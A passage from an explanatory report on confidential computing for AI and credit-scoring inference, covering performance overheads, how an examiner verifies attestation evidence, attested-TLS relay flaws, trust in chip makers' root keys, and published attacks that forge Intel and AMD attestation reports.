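| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 10 requests per second | 15.0% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 5 requests per second | 17.5% less throughput |
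| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 128 tokens in and out, batches of 1 to 64 | 35–74% more time between tokens |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | 1,024 tokens in and out, 4 to 256 requests at once | 2.0–7.5% less throughput |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, measured as percentages of throughput with confidential computing on. The table instead shows the gaps as percentages of normal throughput, consistent with the other throughput results.

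The results of Zhu and Schambach seem to conflict, since both teams ran the same 8-billion-parameter model on an H200. Schambach and colleagues used NVIDIA serving software that they had tuned for the GPU, with weights compressed to 8 bits. This setup computes each token faster, which leaves less time to hide the fixed delays. That probably explains part of the difference, but neither team tested it. Within their own results, the slowdown shrank as batches grew.

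Confidential computing can slow a larger model more than a smaller one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it slowed the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model more than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the GPU has less to compute per step than the model's size suggests. Yin and Wang found the same pattern on a B300 GPU, where two mixture-of-experts models lost 25–28% of their speed and two conventional models lost 13–14%.

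Confidential mode may also make a service reach its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests. With it on, the Qwen model on the H100 stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, when it completed 0.84 per second. With it off, throughput rose until about 40 simultaneous requests and reached 1.01 per second. A lender that tests its service under light load could therefore rent too little capacity for peak demand.

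### How much of the loss comes from software

Some of the largest slowdowns occur when confidential mode stops serving software from copying data and computing at the same time. Asad and Grunseid ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one B200 GPU with an unmodified version of SGLang, a common serving program. In confidential mode, SGLang had to wait at every step for the GPU to send the new tokens back to the CPU, and throughput fell by 34–39%.

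They then moved the transfer to a separate thread so the main program could continue. With this and other patches, the loss was within measurement noise in most tests of a 72-billion-parameter model, although one combination of long input and output still lost 6.5%. Asad and Grunseid present this as a fall from 35–39% to under 1%, but the two figures come from different models, and the larger model would hide delays better even without the patches. In a more direct comparison on a single GPU, the patch reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching normal operation.

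Yin and Wang recovered part of the lost throughput by changing one setting in vLLM, another serving program. With 128 simultaneous requests to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300, confidential mode reduced throughput from 4,522 tokens per second to 3,550, a loss of 21%. Turning off the feature that tries to overlap copying with computation raised it to 4,104, which cut the loss to 9%. The same change slows the service when confidential mode is off, so an operator has to tune a confidential machine separately rather than copy the usual settings.

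Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs, but an operator can reduce that traffic by using fewer GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s with 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens, and found that confidential mode slowed it by about 3%. On four B200s the slowdown was 1.5%, and throughput was still 94% of what it was on eight. Halving the number of GPUs would save the operator far more money than confidential mode costs.

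The evidence on these fixes comes mainly from firms with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which runs a cloud service based on TEEs. Asad and Grunseid compared the two modes on the same server and repeated their main measurement five times in each mode. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 results come from single runs on borrowed hardware, so small differences between them mean little.

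### Models that run on the processor

A credit-scoring model that runs only on the processor avoids the encrypted channel. It is still slowed, mainly by memory encryption and, in a confidential virtual machine, by virtualization itself. Chrapek and colleagues measured both effects with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one 32-core Intel processor, using 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens. SGX reduced throughput by 4.8–6.2% and TDX by 5.5–10.7% compared with running directly on the machine. TDX reduced throughput by 3.0–7.0% compared with an ordinary virtual machine, which the lender would probably rent anyway.

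Overhead grew when the model ran across two processors in one server, to 12–24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX, largely because the software could not keep data in the memory nearest the processor using it. A lender should therefore keep a protected model on one processor if it fits.

A CPU may also be cheaper for light workloads. At Google Cloud's spot prices, Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with Intel's TDX for small batches. The CPU's price advantage shrank with longer inputs and disappeared at a batch size of 128. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware.

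None of the speed tests above included a conventional credit model, which is thousands of times smaller than any of these language models. *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023) describes how Credora, a company that scores borrowers in cryptocurrency finance, ran the calculations for a commercial service inside SGX, so such models can run in a TEE. Even a large relative slowdown would probably matter little. If a score normally took one millisecond and protection doubled that, a thousand applications would take one second longer.

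### The cost of a thousand loan files

Suppose instead that the lender uses a large language model to read each file, perhaps 1,024 tokens long, and write a short assessment of 256 tokens. Asad and Grunseid tested these lengths with MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, with 32 requests in progress at once. Confidential computing reduced throughput from 1,701 to 1,456 output tokens per second, a loss of 14.4%. The loss is much greater than the 3% for long answers because the GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the input, and reading takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

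A thousand assessments contain 256,000 output tokens. Dividing by the throughput gives the time, and an assumed rent of $40 per hour for the eight-GPU server gives the cost:

| | Normal | Confidential | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 1,000 files | 150.5 seconds | 175.8 seconds | 25.3 seconds |
| Cost at $40 per hour | $1.67 | $1.95 | $0.28 |

Throughput falls by 14.4%, so the same work takes 16.8% longer (1/0.856 ≈ 1.168). This was a single run, and Asad and Grunseid estimate the noise in such runs at about two percentage points, so the added time could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 30 seconds. If the cloud company also charged 10% more for confidential machines, that would add another 20 cents.

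This calculation assumes a server that is always busy. A lender with a thousand files a day would use the server for about three minutes, and if it rented the server all day, the slowdown would not change the bill. Yin and Wang found a loss of only 1.1% when they limited requests to GPT-OSS-120B to 1.19 per second, because the GPU had spare capacity. If the lender starts the server only for the daily batch, loading the model could take longer than the 25 seconds added by the slowdown.

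The calculation also leaves out the time to make each receipt, which none of these studies measured. Hashing and signing a short record should take far less time than the assessment itself, so waiting for the outside timestamp and log will probably cause most of the delay.

Other gaps in the measurements affect larger services. Wang and colleagues report averages and medians but not the slowest requests, which often determine whether a service meets its promised response time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data sent between servers must pass through the processor and its encrypted channel. The planned replacement for staging buffers should make copying faster, but the hardware and drivers in these tests did not yet support it.

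## Checking the hardware's evidence and relying on the vendor's root key

A year after the refusal, the lender gives the examiner the decision receipt, the attestation reports for that session and their certificates. Before she can rely on these files, someone has to check that they are genuine and concern this decision.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, names the parties to such a check in RFC 9334, its architecture for remote attestation procedures. The attester produces the evidence. The verifier compares it with the measurements expected from approved software, called reference values, and reports a result. The relying party decides what to do with that result. In the loan case, the lender's protected machine is the attester, the examiner is the relying party and her technical staff can act as the verifier.

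The lender might instead offer her a result from an outside verifier. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) announces a hosting service in which Intel appraises the evidence and signs a token stating the result. The foundation calls Intel an independent third party because Intel does not run the workload. But Intel also certifies the chip's key, so an examiner who accepts the token relies on one company for both the evidence and its appraisal. She also accepts the policy used in the appraisal, which the hosting firm wrote unless its customer supplied another.

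### The order of checks

Her staff first check the signature on the processor's report, then the certificate for the key that signed it, and so on up to the vendor's root key. They should get the root's public key from the chip maker, not from the lender's files. Otherwise the lender could create its own root key, certify a chip that does not exist and sign a report for a program that never ran. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also puts these signature checks before reading the report's contents.

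A valid chain shows only that the chip maker certified the key at some point. The chip maker may have revoked it since, for instance after attackers extracted it from a chip, so the staff check the published revocation lists. They also compare the firmware versions in the report with the chip maker's security notices. Without these checks, the lender could sign reports with a stolen key, or run old firmware with a known flaw and exploit it to tamper with the program from outside.

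The firmware check can have a different result a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026 that a malicious host could forge SEV-SNP reports. The example receipt dates from 12 March 2026, so evidence from a vulnerable AMD machine could have passed every check that day. The examiner should judge the firmware by what is known now. If an attacker stole a key after the decision, the receipt's outside timestamp helps her, because someone who stole the key in June cannot obtain a timestamp from March. Often, though, nobody knows exactly when a key was stolen.

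The staff then check the nonce in the report against the record of the outside party that issued the nonce. Without this check, a lender that had copied an old session's signing key could keep using that session's report for months after restarting the machine with different software.

Another field in the report shows whether the machine was in debug mode. If it was, the host could have copied the signing key and produced a receipt for any score. The debug field is separate from the measurement, so a machine in debug mode can still have the expected measurement.

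The staff then compare the measurements with the reference values. If they skipped this step, the lender could use genuine hardware to run a program that signs whatever score a loan officer types in. An incomplete comparison can be almost as bad. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the IETF, lists a critical flaw in Contrast, Edgeless Systems' product for running software containers in TEEs. The policies that Contrast generated did not detect every substitution of one software image for another.

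If the lender used a GPU, the examiner has a second report, and both reports can be genuine even if the two devices never worked together. The lender could show her a report from a well-protected GPU but run the model on a different one. To prevent this, the approved program should send the GPU a fresh nonce, check its report, and open the encrypted session with that same GPU before loading the weights. The program should not sign a receipt until it has completed these steps.

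Finally, the staff hash the public key that verifies the receipt and look for the same hash in the processor's report. Without this check, the lender could attach a genuine report to a receipt signed with its own key. Cocos AI, a system for confidential computing on AI workloads, could accept reports from AMD machines even if the field for this hash was empty or missing, according to an advisory in the draft by Sardar and colleagues. The advisory rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10 for severity.

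A matching hash still does not show that the private key is secret. The hardware signs the 64 bytes without interpreting them, so the report would look the same if the program had generated a predictable key. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could cause a random-number instruction to return poorly random values while indicating success. They do not claim that anyone has broken an attestation this way, but a reviewer of the credit program should check how it generates its keys.

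### Where reference values come from

The reference values for one machine usually come from several organisations. The chip maker publishes values for its own firmware, the cloud company knows the virtual firmware that starts the machine, and the supplier compiles the credit program. If the examiner takes all the values from the lender, she is only checking the lender's evidence against the lender's own figures. The supplier should file its value with the supervisor when the lender's model is approved, and a reviewer should be able to reproduce that value from the source code. Wilde and colleagues succeeded in ten of 115 attempts, which suggests that few developers now make this possible.

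Even with reproducible builds, a supplier could approve a second version for one favoured customer. A public, append-only log makes this harder. The supplier enters the measurement of every release in the log, and verifiers reject any measurement that is not there. The supplier would then have to log a special version's measurement to get a valid receipt from it, and competitors, researchers and the supervisor could see the entry and ask for the source.

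If the source stays secret, an outsider learns little from the hash, because nobody can reconstruct a program from it. She can tell that the lender ran the same version in March as in January, or that a new version appeared a week before refusals rose, but not what the program does. An examiner with legal powers can demand the source under a duty of confidentiality, but the applicant has to trust the examiner or another reviewer.

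Some code may also go unmeasured. ANSSI points out that a host can add memory pages after start-up whose contents the report does not cover. The usual remedy is a chain in which each component verifies the next before starting it. ANSSI concluded in October 2025 that customers could not check this whole chain on any cloud company's confidential virtual machines. Cloud companies often withhold the initial firmware from review, and the checks usually stop once the operating system has started, before the customer's own program loads. A lender with expert engineers can close these gaps on a rented physical server that it controls.

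Many cloud machines record the later start-up steps in a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip. Some cloud companies run it outside the confidential virtual machine, where the customer cannot verify it. In *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, Sardar (2025) uses Microsoft Azure as an example and asks who owns the secret from which the virtual TPM's main key is derived, and who signs that key. If the cloud company controls both the secret and the signing, the examiner must trust the company for every measurement in that TPM.

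The security firm Trail of Bits found such gaps when it audited the TEEs in which WhatsApp runs AI features, such as summaries, on users' messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that undermined the system's privacy, all of which Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed. It also warns that any unmeasured input can become a vulnerability.

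### Verifying one machine while encrypting to another

The examiner reads stored files, but other parties have to check a machine while connected to it. The lender's office, for example, sends the applicant's figures to the protected machine over the network, and needs to know that the machine it verified is the one that will receive them.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects most internet connections. The client and server exchange fresh random values and compute a shared secret, from which they derive encryption keys. The server then proves its identity with a certificate and a signature. In attested TLS, the server sends an attestation report with the certificate or in place of it. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced Intel's version, warned of relay attacks, in which a compromised machine presents another machine's evidence.

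Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led two studies of attested TLS, which press coverage in July 2026 partly merged. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, which summarizes a report in The Register, first calls the problem diversion and then describes relay.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined how connections can be diverted under Intel's protocol and a proposed IETF standard, both of which replace the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns that it has reached a protected machine with approved software, but not whose machine it is. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), also a draft, an attacker who has the attestation key of any one machine anywhere can redirect the connection to that machine. The lender's office could therefore send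 the applicant's figures to a stranger's compromised server and still see a valid report.

For the second study, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, assumed that the diversion problem had been solved and looked for relay attacks. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The model covers systems that send the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. Such systems try to tie the evidence to the connection by having the hardware sign some value from it. The researchers tested seven choices:

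| Value that the hardware signs | Products or proposals that use it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI system, as analysed in July |
| Separate nonce for attestation | None named |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | None named |
| Server's public key | None named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
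| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An IETF draft on attested TLS |

A secure binding has to satisfy this rule for any piece of evidence *e*:

if a client accepts *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and a server produced *e* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* = *y*.

The most important secret is the key that encrypts the application data, such as the applicant's income. None of the seven choices satisfied the rule for that key, because the server sends its evidence before the key exists, so the evidence can't contain it. Both sides derive the key from the whole handshake up to the server's last message, which comes after the evidence.

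If the hardware signs only the client's nonce, an attacker can answer the client's connection request, forward the nonce to a genuine protected machine, and pass that machine's report back. The client finds its nonce in a valid report and starts sending data that the attacker can decrypt.

If the hardware also signs the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. This is true of the Cocos AI flaw, CVE-2026-33697, which has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both Intel and AMD hardware. It states that an attacker must first extract the key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes instructions. No patch existed when the entry appeared on 26 March 2026. The suggested precautions, such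 as current firmware and certificates for both sides, reduce the risk but don't remove it.

Sardar and colleagues compare this score with lower ones for several attacks on the hardware and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because two of the hardware attacks on their list have no catalogue entry, and Intel and AMD do not count physical attacks as breaches of what they promise. A low or missing score can therefore reflect the limits of what the vendors promise as much as the danger of the attack.

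Developers of affected products have responded at different speeds. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding and lists the supplier's own product as vulnerable. In July 2026, the consortium archived its prototype and the IETF draft was withdrawn. Privasys, another affected supplier, moved two of its software libraries to a different method in September. Sardar and colleagues' September draft still rates Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

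The researchers' main recommendation is to attest after the handshake. By then, both sides can compute an exporter, a value derived from the finished connection's secrets, and the protected machine can have the hardware sign it. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different exporters, so the relayed report fails the client's check. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF's TLS group, Sardar argues that evidence not linked to the connection in this way can still be relayed.

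Others have proposed repairs that keep more of the existing software or add another check:

- *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests that the server's random value for the current session came from inside the protected machine. It holds back the client's data until the check succeeds, and applications need no changes.
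- Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, concentrate on the TLS private key. They propose protecting it with SVSM, a small module inside an AMD virtual machine that runs with more privilege than the operating system.
- *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds an endorsement from the organisation that owns the machine. This counters both diversion and relay, provided the client can trust the organisation to keep physical attackers out.

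In the loan example, a relay attack mainly puts the applicant's figures at risk. The supplier's key server is less exposed because it sends the model's key in encrypted form, and a relay cannot decrypt it without the program's private key. The decision receipt also remains trustworthy, because the attacker's machine cannot sign with the session's key. Like the sixth choice in the table, the receipt relies on a nonce and a public key, but the examiner only needs to know which program signed it, not who was at the other end of a connection. If someone extracts the signing key, neither the connection nor the receipt can be trusted.

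### Who holds the root key

Every check so far relies on a root key that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA holds, and each company issues the certificates for its own chips. On AMD machines, the firmware derives the chip's key from secrets in the chip and from the firmware version. AMD can also issue a key for a cloud company to load on its own machines. The attestation report then identifies the machine as one of that company's, but doesn't identify the particular chip.

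A chip maker could certify a key that is not in any chip if it turned dishonest, lost control of its root key or received a secret government order. Whoever held the certified key could then sign a report showing the approved measurement, the right nonce and debug mode off, even if the program ran on an ordinary computer or never ran. The chip maker could also sign firmware with a back door, or have its verification service approve a bad report. In any of these cases, the examiner's staff would find nothing wrong. ANSSI notes that confidential computing is not claimed to protect against the manufacturer, its supply chain or anyone powerful enough to coerce them.

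Using more than one vendor helps only if the examiner requires matching receipts from all of them. Suppose each of two vendors has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. If she accepts a receipt from either, a forger needs to compromise only one, and the chance that a forgery is possible rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If she requires both receipts to match, it falls to 0.01² = 0.01%. The lender would then have to score every applicant once on an Intel machine and once on an AMD machine, which costs little for a small credit model but roughly doubles the bill for a large one. The benefit is also smaller than calculated here because the two risks are not fully independent. Intel and AMD are both American companies, so one government could compel both.

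An Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU does not give her this protection, because the two reports she receives cover different parts of the computation. A forged processor report can hide that a different program ran, and a compromised GPU can return wrong results to an honest program, so someone who wants to cheat needs to defeat only one vendor's security.

A second signature can also come from another kind of organisation. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the chip maker's root key with the data centre owner's, because ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is. It assumes that a cloud company would not risk its reputation by tampering with its own servers, which does not help if the lender owns the data centre. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026) reports that DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates,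 will act as an outside root of trust for machines in Google Cloud. DigiCert's signature could make it harder for Google to forge evidence, but the isolation inside the chip would still depend on the chip maker.

### The argument over trusting the chip maker

According to an essay in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, TEEs "decouple who runs the chip" from who secures it. Critics and vendors disagree about the value of this separation.

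*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), takes up the question for private messages. It starts from the assumption that only the participants in a conversation can read it, which end-to-end encryption supports with mathematical guarantees. An AI service in a TEE replaces part of that guarantee with trust in a chip maker and in whoever reviews the software. The ACLU, which also objects to AI in secure messaging, argues that such a service needs confidential data, unaltered code and attestation all at once. These objections have less force for the loan, because the lender must read the applicant's file anyway. The TEE gives the examiner evidence she would otherwise lack, and the applicant gives up no existing encryption.

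Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is concerned about dependence on foreign suppliers. Its spokesperson Carina Hilt told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty", because customers still depend on other services, such as identity and key management. Sardar and colleagues quote her in support of their findings on attested TLS, but her statement is about sovereignty and doesn't mention the flaw they describe. Her point matters to a European bank that keeps its model's key in an American cloud company's key service, even if the attestation is sound.

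The vendors' replies address only part of the objections. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD answered a recent attack on their memory encryption by noting that it requires physical access, which their threat models exclude. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) accepts Sardar's results but replies that they concern one way of tying evidence to a connection, not the hardware's root of trust. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, and he recommends his company's practice of attesting a machine before giving it any secrets. He is right about where the flaw lies, but customers still have to rely on the vendor's root key. *Trust is Good*, by the German internet industry association eco, presents confidential computing as a way to process data without losing control over it,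 but this is true only for customers who already trust the chip maker.

A chip maker has little reason to forge evidence about a single refused loan, so an examiner can reasonably accept its root key. The lender has a much stronger motive, and if it runs the model in its own building, it also has physical access to the machine. ANSSI advises against relying on confidential computing in that situation, where a hostile administrator may mount a targeted attack. None of the platforms it reviewed had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, the international standard for testing security products. The examiner has better evidence if an unrelated cloud company hosts the machine, because the lender would then need that company's help to attack the hardware.

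## Attacks on hardware attestation

Someone can produce false evidence about the refused loan by copying a private key out of protected memory and signing a false statement with it, or by making genuine hardware sign a report about the wrong program. Researchers have done both on recent Intel and AMD processors. Some attacks need only control of the host's software, which every cloud company has over its own machines. Others need a few minutes of physical access to the server's memory modules.

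### From a leaked key to a false report

The host cannot read a protected program's memory directly, but it still allocates that memory, controls the timers and shares the processor. Wilke's doctoral thesis on Intel's and AMD's TEEs, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025), describes how each of these can become a side channel.

Some leaks come from the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The host times its own memory accesses, and a slow one suggests that the protected program has just pushed the host's data out of the cache. The host also allocates memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, and can observe which page the program uses next. If the credit program keeps its code for refusals on a separate page, the host learns the outcome without reading any data. The host can also set a timer to interrupt the program after every instruction,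 which turns these rough observations into a detailed trace. Intel's TDX includes a countermeasure against this single-stepping, but Wilke found a way to avoid triggering it.

The memory encryption itself can also leak. In simplified form, the processor computes

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *m*)

where *k* is the virtual machine's key, *a* is the memory address, *m* is the data and *c* is the ciphertext. Nothing else enters the calculation, so equal data at the same address always give equal ciphertext. An observer who sees *c* return to an earlier value knows that *m* has returned to its earlier value as well.

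Programmers can write a signing routine so that its timing and memory accesses do not depend on the secret key. This constant-time code closes the cache and page leaks, but the values it writes to memory still depend on the key, and Wilke extracted keys from such code on SEV-SNP by watching the ciphertext. SGX and TDX prevent host software from reading the ciphertext, but SEV-SNP originally prevented only writing. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes an attack that uses the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages in memory to compare the ciphertext of secret data with that of data the attacker has chosen. AMD has since added an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that blocks reading too.

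A side channel threatens the applicant's privacy. If it leaks a signing key, it also threatens the examiner's evidence, because her staff cannot tell a signature made with the copied key from a genuine one.

The damage depends on which key leaks. The lender can use the credit program's session key to forge receipts for that session. If it has the chip's attestation key, it can forge entire attestation reports, including the approved measurement and a session key it made itself. An attacker could also use the attestation key to divert attested TLS connections.

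Leaks of this kind still occur on recent AMD processors. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that StackWarp, an attack that makes a protected virtual machine miscalculate, can recover a 2048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature. AMD had released microcode updates (changes to the processor's low-level code) in July and October 2025. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The researchers had changed the machine's kernel to pause while the key was within reach; a real attacker would have to find that moment by single-stepping. According to *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own account, the data leak because the processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where in the cache to look, and two addresses can have the same hash.

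PowerHooK, another software attack on SEV-SNP, extracts bytes of an encryption key from power readings, replaying parts of the victim's code to make the readings clearer. AMD considers it a new way of exploiting known weaknesses and notes that the attack needs access to the processor's power-reporting interface.

### Attacks that need only the host's software

An attacker who can make the hardware sign a false report does not need to steal a key. Several attacks on AMD machines produce false reports by corrupting the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. AMD's separate security processor fills in the table when the server starts. If the table is wrong from the start, the hypervisor can later change memory that it should not be able to. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes an early example, in which the main processor's cores interfere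 with the table while the security processor is still setting it up.

*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, described an attack that keeps the table from being filled. A server's BIOS is the first software that its main processor runs, and it sets rules for routing data between parts of the chip. The researchers found that the rules for peripheral devices take priority over those for main memory, so a malicious BIOS can send the security processor's writes to the wrong place. Start-up continues as usual with the table blank, which let the researchers forge attestation reports and switch on debug mode in a running virtual machine. They needed control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, but no physical access.

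AMD's security promises cover this attack, because AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS. The researchers reported it in August 2025, and AMD released firmware fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December. AMD published its bulletin on the flaw (CVE-2025-54510), *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on 14 April 2026. The bulletin's summary mentions only some products from the newest generation, Zen 5, but its list of fixes also covers the older 7003, 8004 and 9004 series.

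The bulletin also gives the minimum security version a verifier should accept in an attestation report for each series, which is version 5 for the 9005 series. The fix was available when the credit program signed the loan receipt in March, so the examiner's staff can reject the stored report if the lender had not updated its host.

AMD gives the flaw a severity score of only 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already have administrator privileges on the machine. In the loan case, that requirement offers little protection against the host, which always has those privileges.

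The version check works because AMD ties each chip's signing key to its firmware version. The chip contains a secret root seed, from which it derives a chain of further seeds. In simplified form, for one layer of firmware,

*s*₍ᵢ₋₁₎ = H(*s*ᵢ), with *s*₂₅₅ = the root seed.

Firmware with security version *v* receives the seed *s*ᵥ and derives its signing key from it. It can compute the seeds for older versions by hashing, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the seeds for newer ones. A machine with vulnerable firmware therefore cannot forge a valid report from patched firmware.

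Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke this protection on Milan, AMD's 7003 series, the first with SEV-SNP. They loaded an old version of AMD's firmware to trigger a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, which let them run their own code on the security processor. No update can prevent this, because the start-up code cannot be changed and Milan chips always accept the old firmware. The root seed is stored in fuses, which are tiny one-time switches in the chip. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin used this gap to work out the seed. Anyone who has the seed can derive the signing key for every firmware version, including unreleased ones.

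This attack, BadFuse, needs no physical access, and the researchers have published their code. Most of the fixes they suggest would require changes to the chip's design. They found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check decrypted firmware in a way that blocks the first stage, but the fuses on those processors may still be vulnerable to an attacker who gets in another way. Each chip has a different seed, so a forger can imitate only chips they have attacked. An examiner should still give little weight to a report from any 7003-series machine, even if the report shows the latest firmware.

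Newer AMD processors had other flaws. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed a setting on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips so that the security processor ignored recent data in the main processor's caches and used outdated copies instead. This let the hypervisor forge the record that contains a virtual machine's measurement and debug setting. The attack requires only control of the hypervisor, and Schlüter and Shinde report that it always succeeds. AMD accepted that the flaw was in scope and issued an advisory. BreakFAST, a related attack, redirects the security processor's reads and writes to another part of the chip's internal network.

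*Mior*, published by a team at ETH Zurich in November 2026, again targets the Reverse Map Table. The security processor apparently reads back what it has written, so discarding the writes might not be enough. The team instead sent them to a graphics card under its control, which could return the expected values. The check succeeded while part of the real table stayed empty. The team then turned on debug mode in a machine that had it disabled, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, it copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the security processor signed reports with the harmless measurement. The lender's host could use the same method to pass off an altered credit program as the approved one.

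The team calls Mior a software-only attack, although it needs a suitable device, such as a graphics card. This requirement is easy to meet on a server that already has GPUs for AI. According to The Hacker News, Mior works with ciphertext hiding turned on and is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked, so the Fabricked fix does not stop it. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. AMD lists firmware dated 12 August as a fix, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December. An attestation report from an AMD machine in the autumn of 2026 could therefore come from a host that had not received the full update.

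Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least five ways for AMD hosts to undermine SEV-SNP without opening the server. Researchers have examined Intel's processors less closely for such attacks. Schlüter and colleagues considered testing Intel's equivalent of the routing check but gave up because its design is secret and undocumented. The absence of a published attack on that check is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

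### Reading the memory bus

Physical attacks start at the wires between the processor and its memory, where an attacker can plug in an interposer, a small circuit board that observes or alters the traffic. Ciphertext hiding and similar protections restrict only software, so they don't stop an interposer.

BadRAM, an earlier attack from 2024, required only brief access to the memory modules, with no interposer. It made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which Wilke and his co-authors used to forge SEV-SNP reports. SGX and TDX already checked for such duplicates at start-up, and the chip makers later added software fixes. Battering RAM, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, showed the limits of those fixes. According to KU Leuven, an interposer costing less than 50 euros was enough to reach protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. The attack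 works only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

Battering RAM is an active attack because it changes what the memory receives, while WireTap only observes memory traffic. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap's interposer records encrypted memory and builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their likely contents. This is possible because the encryption is deterministic, as in the formula above, and it works best for data with few possible values. WireTap was limited to DDR4.

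In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, a paper by the WireTap researchers (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while previous work had put the cost at about $170,000. They targeted the Intel enclave that certifies the keys used for SGX and TDX reports. While signing, the enclave repeatedly looks up values in a small table, and matching ciphertexts reveal which values it used. Recording a single signing operation was enough to recover the enclave's private key.

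The machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation service rated it trustworthy. With the machine's key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding, even though the code using the keys was constant-time.

TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without breaking the GPU. The researchers ran a language-model service with no TEE protection and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer. Normally, the protected program on the processor has to confirm that the report comes from the GPU it is using. Because the researchers could forge the processor's report, a client had no reason to doubt that this check had taken place. If the lender did the same, the examiner would have a forged report for the processor and a genuine one for a GPU that never processed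 the applicant's file.

Secret Network, a blockchain system based on SGX, shared one master key among all its validating machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key. A supplier that encrypts its weights with the same key for every customer runs a similar risk, because one dishonest customer who extracts that key can expose the weights sent to all of them.

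### Dropping writes to memory

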